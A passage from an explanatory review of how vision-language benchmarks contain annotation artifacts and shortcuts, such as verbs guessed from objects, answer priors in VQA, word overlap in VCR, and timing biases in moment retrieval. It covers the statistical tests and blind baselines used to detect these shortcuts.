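Sharma and colleagues trained word2vec on the captions themselves. In one version, they first joined every pair of nouns in a caption into an extra word and added it to the end of the sentence. "Person is eating an apple" would gain the word "apple-person", which then ended up close to "eat". Without this step, "person" and "apple" might each be close to several other verbs, such as "sit" and "hold". Similarly, captions about riders would move "horse-person" closer to "ride", and the system would probably output "ride" for the woman on the ground.

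An output counted as correct if either of the two verbs appeared in any of the picture's captions. The table gives accuracy on pictures where the system had detected both objects correctly.

| Basis for choosing verbs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two random verbs | 9% |
| The most probable object | 45.8% |
| Two objects, compared with verbs separately | 53.4% |
| Two objects, combined into one word | 57.7% |

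The system could therefore name a suitable verb for more than half of these pictures without any information about posture or movement. Given only one object, it could still do so for 45.8%. The scoring was generous because the system had two guesses and five captions to match. Accuracy was only 31–37% when Sharma and colleagues included pictures with wrongly detected objects.

In another experiment, they captioned pictures by copying captions from training pictures that contained similar objects and looked similar overall. In the copied captions, the verb "ride" was correct 45% of the time and "play" 49%. Some of the errors were probably only differences in wording, because "riding" and "driving" can describe the same picture of a motorcycle.

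Sharma and colleagues built their model to predict verbs from objects, so its accuracy shows that this method works on COCO. It does not show whether a model given the whole picture uses the same method.

### Captions written from nouns

Heuer, Monz and Smeulders (2016), in *Generating captions without looking beyond objects*, applied a similar idea to whole captions. They extracted the nouns from 500,000 captions in COCO's training set, shuffled them, and trained a translation model to turn them back into the original sentence, so that "plate food table woman" became "A woman sitting at a table eating a plate of food".

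For the test, Heuer and colleagues took the nouns from captions that an existing captioning system had written for new pictures. The translation model received these nouns but no picture, and had to supply every other word, including the verbs. They then compared the two sets of captions by how many word sequences each shared with human captions. The largest difference was for two-word sequences, where the captioning system scored 35.2% and the translation model 32.0%. The smallest was 1.1 points, for four-word sequences.

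The translation model depended on a system that had processed the picture and chosen the nouns. Language alone is of little use for this task. When Fang and colleagues had their language model write captions without any detected words, it scored 1.2 BLEU, compared with 25.7 for their full system. Human captions taken from different pictures scored 1.7. A few nouns from the picture evidently account for most of the BLEU score.

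These scores also depend little on whether the verbs were right. Heuer and colleagues calculated how the scores of three captioning systems would change if the systems got every word of a given type right or wrong. Getting every noun wrong would lower the scores by at least about 19 points on single words. Getting every verb right would add at most about 3 points on single words and 1.7–2.6 on four-word sequences. The translation model could therefore have chosen many wrong verbs and still scored nearly as well as the original system.

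One of their examples is a photograph of a woman and a dog playing tug of war with a frisbee. "Woman and dog with frisbee on grass near fence" is accurate, but a better caption would mention the tug of war. A model that received only "woman", "dog" and "frisbee" would be more likely to write about throwing or catching. The woman with the horse presents the same problem, because "woman" and "horse" are the right nouns whether she is riding, leading or grooming it.

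### Verbs that predict the time of an event

Moment retrieval provides more direct evidence that a verb can replace visual information. In this task, a model receives a video and a sentence and must find the start and end of the moment the sentence describes.

Two datasets, Charades-STA and ActivityNet Captions, are in common use, and *Annotations Are Not All You Need* (2026) still tests its method on both. Charades-STA has 16,128 video-sentence pairs. Its videos mainly show indoor activities and last about half a minute. Its makers produced the sentences by splitting up longer descriptions and matching keywords, with manual checks. ActivityNet Captions has 100,000 sentences and about 20,000 YouTube videos, which average two minutes.

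Researchers score the answers by intersection over union (IoU), which is the time the predicted and correct moments share, divided by the total time the two cover. An answer usually counts as correct if its IoU is above a threshold such as 0.5 or 0.7.

Suppose somebody plays the guitar during the first 12 seconds of a 30-second video. A model that picks the first half whenever the sentence contains "play" will predict 0–15 seconds. The two moments share 12 seconds and together cover 15, so the IoU is 0.8 and the prediction is correct at either threshold. If the person plays from second 18 to second 28 instead, the same prediction has an IoU of zero.

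In *Challenges in Video Moment Retrieval*, Otani, Nakashima and colleagues (2020) tested how well such rules perform. They built several blind baselines for Charades-STA and ActivityNet Captions. One used only the first verb of the sentence to predict the time. They concluded that both datasets contain substantial biases.

According to *Diversified Augmentation with Domain Adaptation for Debiased Video Temporal Grounding* (2025), most moments described with "play" in a version of Charades-STA fall in the first half of the video. The paper gives an example of a model choosing the first half for such a sentence when the moment came later, but one example doesn't show how common the error is.

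*Can Shuffling Video Benefit Temporal Bias Problem* (2022) points out that the training and test sets of the original datasets have similar patterns of timing, so a model that learns these patterns can do well on both. To prevent this, *A Closer Look at Temporal Sentence Grounding in Videos* (2021) divided the videos differently. In Charades-CD, its new version of Charades-STA, moments described with "cook" occur at completely different times in the training set and in one of the test sets. The 30 most common verbs cover 92.7% of the actions in Charades-CD, compared with 52.9% in the corresponding version of ActivityNet Captions. A short list of verbs and their typical times would therefore help a model more on Charades than on ActivityNet Captions.

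*Diversified Augmentation with Domain Adaptation for Debiased Video Temporal Grounding* also reports that three models became more accurate after researchers altered the training data so that moments occurred at more varied times. On the Charades-CD test set whose timing differs from the original training data, accuracy at an IoU threshold of 0.5 rose from 38.2% to 47.6%, from 35.9% to 39.9% and from 46.7% to 54.9%. The models had probably relied on typical times before the change. The method also used domain adaptation, which may account for part of the gain.

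In moment retrieval, unlike in Vo's example, the sentence already names the activity. The model therefore does not have to decide what is happening, and it uses "play" to guess when it happens.

### Gender and activity

One label can also be a clue to another. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) examined this in *Men Also Like Shopping* using imSitu, a dataset in which each picture has a verb and a list of roles, such as the agent who performs the action. After they removed verbs that do not usually involve people, 212 verbs and about 60,000 pictures remained. Their model scored verbs, roles and nouns together, so it could learn that "woman" often goes with "cooking".

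They measured the association between an activity and men as

b(activity, man) = c(activity, man) / [c(activity, man) + c(activity, woman)]

where c counts how often the two labels occur together. A value of 0.5 means that men and women are equally common. If the value in the model's output is further from 0.5 than in the training data, and on the same side, the model has amplified the bias.

| Activity | Men in training data | Men in model output |
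|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 33% | 16% |
| Serving | 40% | 12% |
| Tuning | 88% | 100% |

The mean amplification across the dataset was 5 points, much smaller than in these examples. The model amplified the bias of about 46% of the verbs. For verbs where one gender made up more than 70% of the training examples, the mean amplification was 7.2 points.

Amplification can result from guessing the more common label whenever a picture is unclear. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can recognise the cook's gender in half the pictures and outputs "woman" for the rest. If a third of the cooks are men, it will label about 17% of the cooks as men, all of them correctly. This is close to the 16% Zhao and colleagues found, although they did not measure how many pictures were unclear. In the unclear half, "woman" is right two times out of three, so the guess improves accuracy even though every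 error mislabels a man.

In this example, the activity influences the label for the person, whereas Vo describes words that influence the label for the activity. A model that scores the two together could be biased in both directions. It might also prefer "cooking" to "repairing" because it has recognised a woman. Zhao and colleagues counted genders within each activity, which does not test for this effect.

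Zhao and colleagues' second dataset was COCO, whose object labels do not distinguish men from women, so they took gender from the captions. They labelled a picture "man" or "woman" if any caption contained the word, and discarded pictures whose captions mentioned both. They then trained a model to predict gender together with 66 kinds of object. The model amplified the associations between gender and objects by an average of 3.6 points. Caption writers sometimes guess a person's gender, so some of those associations may come from their guesses rather than from who appears in the photographs.

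### Tests of verb understanding

The studies of objects, nouns and timing show that a model can often do well without recognising an action. Researchers can test whether a model does recognise the action by keeping a picture the same and changing the verb in its caption.

*VALSE* (Parcalabescu, Cafagna and colleagues, 2022) includes two tests of this kind. In the first, the model has to choose between a correct caption, such as "A man shouts at a woman", and one with a different verb, such as "A man smiles at a woman". In the second, the wrong caption swaps the participants, as in "A woman shouts at a man". A language model generated replacement verbs that fitted the sentence. Three people checked each item, and *VALSE* kept those for which at least two agreed that only the original caption was accurate. This left 648 items with a changed verb and 949 with swapped participants.

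They tested five models that received the picture and two language models, GPT-1 and GPT-2, that received only the captions and chose the more probable one. The table shows how often each model preferred the correct caption, where chance is 50%.

| Model | Received the picture | Changed verb | Exchanged participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | No | 65.4% | 72.2% |
| GPT-2 | No | 66.8% | 76.9% |
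| CLIP | Yes | 75.6% | 68.6% |
| ViLBERT | Yes | 70.7% | 68.3% |
| ViLBERT 12-in-1 | Yes | 65.9% | 58.9% |
| LXMERT | Yes | 54.8% | 45.8% |
| VisualBERT | Yes | 49.2% | 44.4% |

The language models did well because many of the altered captions, such as "A ball throws a tennis player", are implausible even without a picture. A score of 70% on the second test is therefore poor evidence that a model can recognise who is doing what. None of the five models given the picture matched GPT-2 on this test. Only CLIP and ViLBERT beat GPT-2 when the verb changed, and CLIP's lead was less than 9 points.

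Recognising objects was much easier. ViLBERT 12-in-1 was 95.6% accurate at deciding whether something was present in a picture. Parcalabescu and colleagues also cite Hendricks and Nematzadeh's *Probing Image-Language Transformers for Verb Understanding* (2021) as evidence that such models are insensitive to the relation between a verb and its participants.

Poor results on the verb tests don't prove that the models relied on the text. If they had chosen the more plausible sentence, as GPT-2 did, they would have scored about 77% when the participants were swapped, instead of 44–69%. Their errors may come from a general difficulty in matching a picture to one of two nearly identical sentences.

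These models are all several years old. More recently, Cen and colleagues found that video-language models without special training describe the appearance of people and scenes well but have difficulty describing how people move. After they trained Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model, on expert corrections of captions, it outperformed Gemini 3.1 Pro on their benchmark. This suggests that training on careful descriptions of movement helps, but their model had an advantage because the benchmark and the training data followed the same captioning rules.

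InternVL3 tends to name the action associated with the background. This is better evidence that a more recent model uses a shortcut, but the shortcut relies on the scene rather than on caption words.

### Objects as evidence of actions

One possible defence of these models is that objects are legitimate evidence. Most people with a knife and a cake are cutting the cake, and people often make the same inference. Zhao and colleagues themselves note that a model can identify a spatula more easily once it has recognised cooking, because cooks often use spatulas. Without such information, a model would be less accurate.

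Bayes' rule shows when the inference is reasonable. For a picture of a person with a horse, the odds of riding against leading are

P(riding | picture) / P(leading | picture) = [P(picture | riding) / P(picture | leading)] × [P(riding) / P(leading)]

The last ratio reflects how common the two actions are among people with horses. It is 9 in the invented dataset, which has 90 riders and 10 people leading a horse. The ratio before it reflects what this picture shows.

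If a photograph is too blurred to distinguish the two actions, the picture ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 9 to 1, so "riding" is the best guess, with a probability of 90%. If the photograph clearly shows a woman with both feet on the ground, the picture might be 50 times as likely under "leading" as under "riding". The odds then fall to 9/50 and the probability of riding falls to about 15%, so a model that still outputs "riding" is not using the picture.

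Guessing the activity from words or objects is thus easiest to defend when the picture is ambiguous, as in the case Vo describes. It is clearly wrong when the picture contradicts the guess. Photographs in between are harder to judge. The woman holding the reins, for example, is visibly not riding at that moment, but a caption writer might reasonably conclude that she is out for a ride.

The defence also fails where the 9 to 1 ratio does not hold. Most people in a stable's security footage would be leading, feeding or grooming the horses, so a model trained on the photographs would make many mistakes there.

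How people use the captions also matters. Heuer and colleagues mention captions that help visually impaired people. Someone who cannot see the picture cannot know that "riding" was a guess based on the horse, so "a woman with a horse" would serve them better.

### The evidence for Vo's claim

The best-supported part of Vo's claim is that words and objects can predict activities well enough to replace visual evidence on some benchmarks. The evidence for the specific claim about "playing" and "riding" is only indirect, because Sharma and colleagues designed their system to infer verbs from objects, moment-retrieval models predict times rather than activities, and the *VALSE* results do not show why the models failed.

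A direct test would be to show a model the same ambiguous picture with two captions that differ only in the verb, such as "a woman out riding with her horse" and "a woman out walking with her horse", and ask what the woman is doing. If the answer changed with the caption, the model would have relied on the verb. The test would also need pictures that clearly show riding or walking, because trusting a caption is sensible when the picture is ambiguous. Until someone runs such a test on current models, Vo's example is only a plausible hypothesis about them.

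## Questions and answer choices that give the answer away

People who write questions for a visual question answering dataset usually see the picture first, so they seldom ask about things that aren't in it. The wording of a question therefore reveals something about the picture. Multiple-choice options can reveal even more, because the correct option and the distractors often come from different sources.

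### Questions from people who can see the picture

The first version of VQA has about 614,000 questions on 204,000 COCO images. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports how accurate a single fixed answer is for questions that begin the same way.

| Beginning of question | Fixed answer | How often it is right |
|---|---|---|
| "Is there a clock" | yes | 98% |
| "Do you see a" | yes | 87% |
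| "Is the man standing" | no | 69% |
| "What sport is" | tennis | 41% |
| "How many" | 2 | 39% |

The first two skews come from the writing task. People looking at a photograph of a beach rarely ask whether it shows a clock tower. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one picture in 100 shows a clock tower, and that writers ask whether there is one for one in 20 of the pictures that have a tower and one in 100,000 of those that don't. Ten million pictures would then produce 5,000 questions answered "yes" and 99 answered "no", so "yes" would be right 98% of the time.

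The skew toward "yes" would disappear if the person asking could not see the picture. Kafle, Shrestha and Kanan (2019), in *Challenges and Prospects in Vision and Language Research*, list help for visually impaired people among the uses of such systems. If these users asked at random whether the same pictures contained clock towers, the answer would be "yes" only 1% of the time, so a model that had learned to answer "yes" would mislead them almost every time.

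The words "What sport is" do not hint at any particular sport. The preference for "tennis" probably comes from the choice of photographs, because tennis rackets were among the objects that COCO's makers searched for.

Together, these patterns could raise a model's benchmark score substantially. Always answering "yes" scored 27.4%, and a neural network that received only the question scored 48.2%. The best of the three models that also received the picture, the winner of a 2016 competition, scored 60.4%, a vision-blind gap of only about 12 points over the question-only network.

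Even if all answers were equally common overall, a question's wording could still hint at its answer. For example, the answer to "Is there a clock" could more often be "yes", while the answer to "Is the man standing" could more often be "no".

### Rules that combine words and objects

VQA v2 pairs most questions with two similar pictures that have different answers, which makes the question alone a poorer guide. But a few words from the question may still predict the answer once a model has also detected an object. Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, searched VQA v2's training data for rules of this kind:

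1. For each item, they recorded the words in the question, the objects that an automatic detector found in the picture, and the answer.
2. They looked for combinations of words, objects and an answer that occurred at least about eight times.
3. They turned each combination into a rule that predicts the answer from the words and objects.
4. They discarded rules that were right less than 30% of the time, as well as rules that a simpler or more accurate one made unnecessary.

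About 1.12 million rules remained, far more than the roughly 413,000 training examples they came from, because many rules overlap. About 90% of the rules combine words with objects.

| Words in the question | Objects in the picture | Predicted answer | Right in training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| what, sport | racket | tennis | 98.1% of 667 items |
| doing | man, surfboard, hand | surfing | 86.6% of 115 items |
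| what, they, playing | controller | Wii | 100% of 30 items |
| what, color, is, snow | none | white | 90.6% of 95 items |

These rules don't use word order or object positions. The racket rule therefore fails for "What sport field is in the background?" when the picture contains a racket but the answer is soccer. The snow rule fails for a question about a snow suit, because the suit is pink.

Dancette and colleagues then collected the 63,298 validation questions for which every matching rule gives a wrong answer. UpDown, a standard model of the time, scored 33.9% on these questions, compared with 63.5% on the whole validation set. Shortcuts don't account for all of the difference, because "yes" and "no" are much less common among the answers to these questions, so even a model that used no rules would answer fewer of them correctly.

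Cases where a model repeats a rule's mistakes are better evidence. The surfing rule applies to 55 validation questions and is right for 48 of them. UpDown and ViLBERT, a model with more extensive pretraining, both answered "surfing" to all 55, including the seven where that answer was counted as wrong, as expected from the surfboard case. A model that received only the question answered "surfing" to about 13. A few of the seven errors may be differences in wording. Dancette and colleagues also picked out this rule because the models agreed with it so closely, so it shows that models can behave as if they followed such a rule, but not how often they do.

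*Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (Si, Meng and colleagues, 2022) compared nine kinds of cue, including the opening of the question, a keyword, an object and combinations of these. In one example, the question is what type of material the wall behind a bed is made of, and the room also contains a chair. A model that relies on the opening "what type of", the keyword "material" and the chair would answer with the material chairs are usually made of.

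They built a separate test set for each kind of cue. They first grouped questions with the same cue, such as all those with the keyword "banana", and measured how evenly the answers in each group were spread:

H = −Σ p(a) log p(a) / log M

Here, p(a) is the share of answer a in the group and M is the number of different answers. H is 1 if all the answers are equally common. For two answers, a 60–40 split gives 0.97 and a 90–10 split gives 0.47. In groups where H was below 0.9, Si and colleagues kept only the questions with uncommon answers, for which the cue points to the wrong answer.

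LXMERT, the strongest model tested, scored 72.2% on an ordinary test set but averaged 53.7% across the nine special ones. It did worst when the misleading cue was the opening of the question (36.5%) or an object (37.7%). It scored 67.4% when the cue combined an opening, a keyword and an object. Such specific combinations are rare in the training data, so a model has fewer chances to learn them.

The nine results are not independent, because 79% of the questions in the set for question openings also appear in the set for objects. Uncommon answers may also be harder for other reasons. Si and colleagues therefore also changed the training data, keeping its size fixed while raising the share of questions whose answer was common for their cue. As that share rose, UpDown's accuracy on uncommon answers fell substantially for every kind of cue. Its accuracy on common answers stopped improving once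 such questions made up about 30% of the data, so the model needed relatively few examples to learn the usual answers. Some of the fall must be due to having fewer uncommon answers to learn from, but the experiment links the errors to the make-up of the training data.

### Correct options that repeat the question

In a multiple-choice test, a model can compare the options with the question and with each other. Kafle and colleagues note that this format simplifies scoring, but that smart guessing can inflate the results.

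Visual Commonsense Reasoning (VCR) is a set of questions about people in pictures, each with one correct answer and three wrong ones. Tags such as "person1" link the text to individual people. In a second task, the model receives the question and the correct answer and must choose the right reason for that answer.

*A Case Study of the Shortcut Effects in Visual Commonsense Reasoning* (Ye and Kovashka, 2021) gives the example "What does person1 think of person2's dress?" The correct option, that person1 thinks person2 looks stunning in her dress, repeats both person tags and the word "dress", while one distractor, "She does not approve", repeats none of these. The correct option shares the most tags with the text before it in 67.8% of items in the question-and-answer task and 65.2% of items in the task about reasons.

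People often repeat the main words of a question to give a complete answer, and Ye and Kovashka consider this hard to avoid when collecting data. According to Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Dataset Bias Mitigation in Multiple-Choice Visual Question Answering and Beyond*, VCR's makers automatically selected the wrong answer choices from correct answers to other questions, looking for ones that seem relevant to the new question but differ from its correct answer. The people who wrote those answers were responding to another question, so they had no reason to repeat the words of this one.

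To test whether models use the repetition, Ye and Kovashka changed the options while keeping most of their meaning. They replaced the tags in correct options with pronouns, and replaced pronouns and other tags in distractors with the tag from the question. For "Why is person2 in such a rush?", they replaced "He" with "person2" in a distractor that began "He used the wrong ingredients". The accuracy of several leading models fell significantly. Ye and Kovashka acknowledge that any change from the training data tends to lower accuracy, so the fall is not an exact measure of how much the models relied on tags.

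They also hid the one word in each answer option that most affected a trained model's predictions when removed. These were mostly repeated words, pronouns and words that marked the tense. A model that recognized what was happening in the picture should depend more on words for actions and objects.

### A rule that needs no training

Wang and colleagues extended this comparison from tags to all words. Their rule counts the sequences of one, two or three words that each option shares with the question, and chooses the option that shares the most. With O for the number of shared sequences and N for the number of questions, its success rate is

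(1/N) × Σ 1[O(correct option, question) > largest O(distractor, question)]

The term in brackets is 1 if the inequality is true and 0 otherwise. On VCR's question-and-answer task, the rule finds the correct option 66.29% of the time without using the training data or the picture, compared with 25% for guessing. A distractor shares the most sequences in 29.16% of items, and the remaining 4.55% are ties.

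Wang and colleagues also compared the options with the names of objects in the picture instead of with the question. The correct option had the most matches in 42.75% of items and a distractor did in 40.23%, so the clue lies mainly in the overlap between question and answer.

The rule is much less useful on VLEP, where a model must choose the more likely of two future events in a video. The correct option has more overlap in 48.85% of items and the wrong one in 36.19%. With ties broken at random, the rule would be about 56% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

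Sometimes a model can pick the correct answer without the question. Wang and colleagues found that distractors are often very similar to each other but very different from the correct answer, which makes it stand out. They attribute this partly to methods that choose distractors unlike the correct answer to avoid offering a second correct option. Another reason is that the people who write correct answers see the picture, while many distractors come from a person or program without access to it.

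### Visual entailment and its borrowed sentences

Visual entailment is the task of deciding whether a sentence is true, false or undetermined given a picture. Its main dataset, SNLI-VE, is built from SNLI, whose premises are captions of Flickr30k photographs. SNLI-VE replaces each premise with the photograph it describes and keeps the hypotheses.

The workers who wrote SNLI's hypotheses saw only the captions, and their hypotheses contain the same clues to the labels in SNLI-VE. A classifier given only the hypotheses would therefore probably do about as well on SNLI-VE as on SNLI.

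Wang and colleagues report that their overlap rule is right 69.77% of the time on SNLI-VE. This fits the earlier finding that SNLI's workers often wrote true sentences by deleting words from the caption. However, the exact figure is doubtful, because they also report that a wrong option has the most overlap in 45.40% of cases. Both outcomes can't occur in the same case, so the percentages should total at most 100, but they total about 115.

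Because the sentences are borrowed, a model can also lose points for using the photograph. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the sentence "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, because the caption mentions no stick. The photograph might clearly show a stick in the air, or two old dogs with nothing to chase. A model that saw this would choose "true" or "false", and would be marked wrong if the dataset still had the label "neutral". A model that had learned that SNLI's neutral sentences often add a purpose would choose "neutral" and be marked correct.

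### Wrong captions that are easy to reject

Several benchmarks test whether a model understands how the parts of a scene relate to each other, an ability known as compositional understanding. The model receives a picture with two captions and must choose the accurate one. The wrong caption often contains nearly the same words, so recognising the objects is not enough to choose correctly.

Benchmark makers can easily produce wrong captions by swapping or replacing words in correct ones, but the edited captions often describe something that would never happen. For example, swapping the nouns in "a horse eating grass" gives "grass eating a horse", which can be rejected without seeing the picture. Other edits produce ungrammatical sentences. *SugarCrepe* (2023) found that several tests of compositional understanding had these flaws and that models without access to the pictures could reject many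 of the wrong captions.

The *VALSE* test with swapped participants had a similar weakness, which helps explain why GPT-2 did better on it without pictures than every model that received them. The human check in *VALSE* removes captions that were meant to be wrong but happen to be true of the picture. It doesn't remove absurd captions, which require a separate test in which people or models judge the sentences without the picture.

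### Finding the object without the description

Sometimes a model can find the answer from the picture alone. In referring expression recognition, a model receives a picture and a phrase such as "the woman in the red coat", and has to mark the person or object the phrase describes. Cirik and colleagues (2018) showed that a model could often find the right object without the phrase.

Kafle and colleagues explain that the correct box is often easy to guess because there is always exactly one. The annotators' choice of objects may also make guessing easier. If they mostly describe large objects near the centre of a picture, a model can do well by marking the most prominent one. Detecting this problem requires a partial-input baseline that removes the text instead of the picture.

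*To Find Waldo You Need Contextual Cues* (Luo, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) found a similar weakness in Who's Waldo, a dataset of captioned photographs of people. Its makers replaced every name in the captions with the same placeholder, and a model has to match each placeholder to a person in the picture. The table gives accuracy on the original test set.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random matching | 30.9% |
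| Names in order, from the largest person to the smallest | 48.2% |
| Names in order, from left to right among the largest people | 57.7% |
| Trained model | 63.5% |

The trained model beats the best simple rule by less than six points, although that rule uses only the order of the names from the caption. More than half of the test items have captions with no verb. Luo and colleagues argue that such captions usually give no clue to who is who unless one recognises the people, although a phrase like "in a red hat" would help without a verb.

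They removed captions without verbs and captions that list three or more names in a row. On a new test set built this way, the left-to-right rule scored 44.3%, the original model 50.2% and random matching 31.0%, so the rule still helps when the caption describes an action. Photo captions commonly list people from left to right, which makes the rule a sensible way to identify people in an archive. It is a shortcut in Who's Waldo because Luo and colleagues and the dataset's makers want to test whether a model can connect a description of people's behaviour with what the picture shows.

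### Tests with unanswerable questions

Newer benchmarks test whether a vision-language model recognises when a picture lacks the information needed to answer a question. Their makers usually start with answerable items and alter some of them, and the alteration can become an annotation artifact.

He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, looked for such traces in three benchmarks. They gave Qwen2.5-VL, an open-weight vision-language model, either only the text or only the picture from each item. They recorded the model's internal activity just before it would have begun its answer, and trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from this activity whether the item was answerable. They tested the probe on items it had not been trained on. The table includes the score for always guessing the more common label.

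| Benchmark | Why items are unanswerable | Text only | Picture only | More common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-UPD | The correct option is missing | 99.8% | 57.4% | 57.4% |
| MM-UPD | The options do not fit the question | 98.1% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| MM-UPD | The question does not fit the picture | 50.0% | 74.7% | 50.0% |
| TUBench | Some cells in a table are blank | 50.0% | 99.7% | 50.0% |

When the correct option is missing, the number of options may be enough to identify the altered items. For questions that do not fit the picture, MM-UPD combines material from different sources, and the probe could partly distinguish the sources by their pictures, much as networks in earlier experiments identified the dataset an image came from.

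The 98.1% for options that do not fit the question is less of a problem, because the text legitimately reveals the label. "Tuesday", for example, does not answer a question about the colour of a car. But these items are a poor test of how well a model uses pictures.

The third benchmark, UNK-VQA, gave away much less. The probe scored 54.0% with the text and 52.6% with the picture, no better than always guessing the more common label.

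The probes learned from the correct labels, which a model normally does not receive during testing, so their scores show that a clue exists but not that tested models use it. The risk is greater when developers train a model on such data. A model trained on TUBench's tables could learn to decline to answer whenever it detects a blank cell, even if the question is about a different cell. Adding answerable questions about tables with blank cells would expose that rule.

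He and Chen also built their own benchmark, VAD-R, from unaltered photographs. Their probes scored about 48% on it with either kind of input, partly because He and Chen had used a text-only probe on the same Qwen model to remove the questions that were easiest to classify.

On VAD-R, eight open-weight models that received just the question declined to answer only 11.4% of the unanswerable ones on average. When He and Chen asked them whether the question was answerable, they recognised 78.0%. For three closed models, the figure rose from 16.3% to 94.9%, but these models also wrongly rejected almost a third of the answerable questions. A benchmark that offers "unanswerable" as an option gives a similar hint, so a high score on it does not mean that a model will decline to answer without the hint.

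## How artifacts and shortcut use are measured

He and Chen used probes to find clues in two benchmarks, but did not show whether the tested models rely on them. Researchers check whether a dataset contains a usable clue by analysing the data or training a partial-input baseline. Checking whether a particular model relies on that clue requires a separate test, in which they change the trained model's input and record what happens to its output.

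### Testing one word at a time

On its own, pointwise mutual information (PMI) takes no account of how often a word occurs. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a significance test that does. Suppose a word occurs n times. Let p̂ be the share of these occurrences that have a given label, and p₀ the share to expect if the word gave no information. The test calculates

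z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

The denominator is the standard error, roughly how far p̂ tends to stray from p₀ by chance.

For example, a word might occur in 400 items of a task with three equally common labels, and 200 of those items might have the same label. Then p̂ is 0.5, p₀ is 1/3 and the standard error is √(0.222 / 400), or about 0.0236, so z is about 7.1. If the word occurred in only 20 items, 10 of them with that label, z would be about 1.6, but the PMI would be the same.

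Testing thousands of words will produce some high z-values by chance. SNLI has about 28,000 different words, so Gardner and colleagues divided their significance level of 0.01 by that number, giving a threshold of about z = 5. A word reaches this threshold after about 200 occurrences if half of them are under one label, and after about 20,000 if 35% are.

Far more words in SNLI passed the test than a PMI ranking would suggest. The words "for" and "to" had the two highest values for neutral sentences, though they are very common and only slightly skewed toward that label. This fits the workers' habit of adding a purpose to neutral sentences.

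A high z makes chance an unlikely explanation for a word's association with a label, but the word may still be a weak predictor of that label. Gardner and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model of biased writing in a task with two labels. Writers discard an example with probability r if a certain word appears with the label they don't associate with it. Of the word's remaining occurrences, a fraction 1/(2 − r) then have the other label, which is 52.6% for r = 0.1. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't change this percentage but keeps raising z, which passes 5 after about 9,000 occurrences of the word.

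The choice of p₀ is contested. Setting it to 1/3 assumes that no single word should predict the label in a sound dataset. Gardner and colleagues argue that a competent reader knows "amazing" can be negated or sarcastic, so a model that relies on the word has learned how people write reviews rather than how language expresses an opinion. They accept that the correlation helps anyone who only wants to classify reviews. Eisenstein objected that statistics cannot separate relevant words like "amazing" from accidental ones.

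One of Gardner and colleagues' own results supports him. They also applied the test to phrases that could belong to either a verb or a noun, and found that the combination of "have" and "of" strongly predicted that the phrase belonged to the noun. They note that this is not an artifact, because a phrase with "of" hardly ever belongs to the verb "have" in modern English. The test would similarly flag "surfboard" as a predictor of "surfing", regardless of what caused the link.

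### Training on the test set

A test of single words misses clues that depend on combinations of words. A blind baseline can find these clues, but it needs training data, and most of the recent multimodal benchmarks have only a test set. Prompting a model to guess without the image shows what it can already answer, but not what it could learn from the benchmark's own patterns.

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, proposed a check for designers to run before they release a benchmark. Their Test-set Stress-Test works as follows:

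1. Split the questions at random into five parts, or folds.
2. Train a text-only language model on the questions, answer options and correct answers in four folds.
3. Score the model on the fifth fold.
4. Repeat this until every fold has served as the fifth, and average the scores over all questions.
5. Subtract the score of the same language model before training.

Qwen2-7B, a small open-weight model, was scored on multiple-choice questions by the probability it gave to the correct option. On questions with a numerical answer, it received partial credit for close answers.

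Two of the benchmarks in the table, VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, use questions generated from templates. VSI-Bench's questions are about the number, size and position of objects in videos of rooms, and CV-Bench has similar questions about pictures. MMMU contains college-level questions from many subjects. MMStar excludes questions that language models could answer without the picture, and its final questions were chosen by hand from those that remained.

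| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| MMMU, multiple choice | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

Some of the patterns behind the large gains are easy to find. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2". Brown and colleagues counted the answers to CV-Bench questions about which of two objects is closer. "Books" is correct in 60 of the 64 questions that offer it, and "bookcase" is wrong in all 42 that offer it. Gardner and colleagues' test, with p₀ = 1/2, gives a z of 7.0 for "books".

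Subtracting the untrained score separates such patterns from what the model already knew, because prior knowledge raises both scores. The untrained model scored about the same on MMStar (24.2%) and the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench (25.5%), so an ordinary blind test would not distinguish the two. Training added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on the VSI-Bench questions.

MMMU shows the opposite pattern. Training Qwen2-7B on its text did not improve accuracy, yet GPT-4o, a much stronger model, answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the picture. Brown and colleagues conclude that blind success on MMMU comes mostly from knowledge acquired in pretraining. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. It combines results from two different models, and Qwen2-7B had only 847 MMMU questions to learn from, compared with 5,130 in VSI-Bench. GPT-4o may also have seen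 some MMMU questions during training, in which case its score would partly reflect leakage rather than general knowledge.

The gains depend on how answers are scored. If a question counts as solved when the correct option is the most probable one, the gain on MMMU is 5.4 points instead of −0.7. On CV-Bench, the untrained model often began its answer with a word instead of an option letter. Brown and colleagues gave these answers the credit expected from guessing; counting them as wrong would raise the gain to about 18 points. On VSI-Bench, several questions can concern the same room, so a model might learn about that room from the other folds. Keeping each room's questions in one fold reduced the gain from 17.9 to 17.0 points.

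Models under evaluation do not normally train on the test answers, so these scores measure only the opportunity for shortcut use. To find out whether models could exploit it without access to the test set, Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B, a video-language model, on 10,000 new questions that they generated from VSI-Bench's templates using other rooms. Its score rose from 36.7% to 57.1% with the video and from 25.9% to 44.7% without it. Template patterns learned from ordinary training data therefore carry over to the test. The similar gains suggest that much of the improvement with video also came from the text, but a model that receives the video may have learned something different from one that doesn't.

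### Clues that partial-input baselines miss

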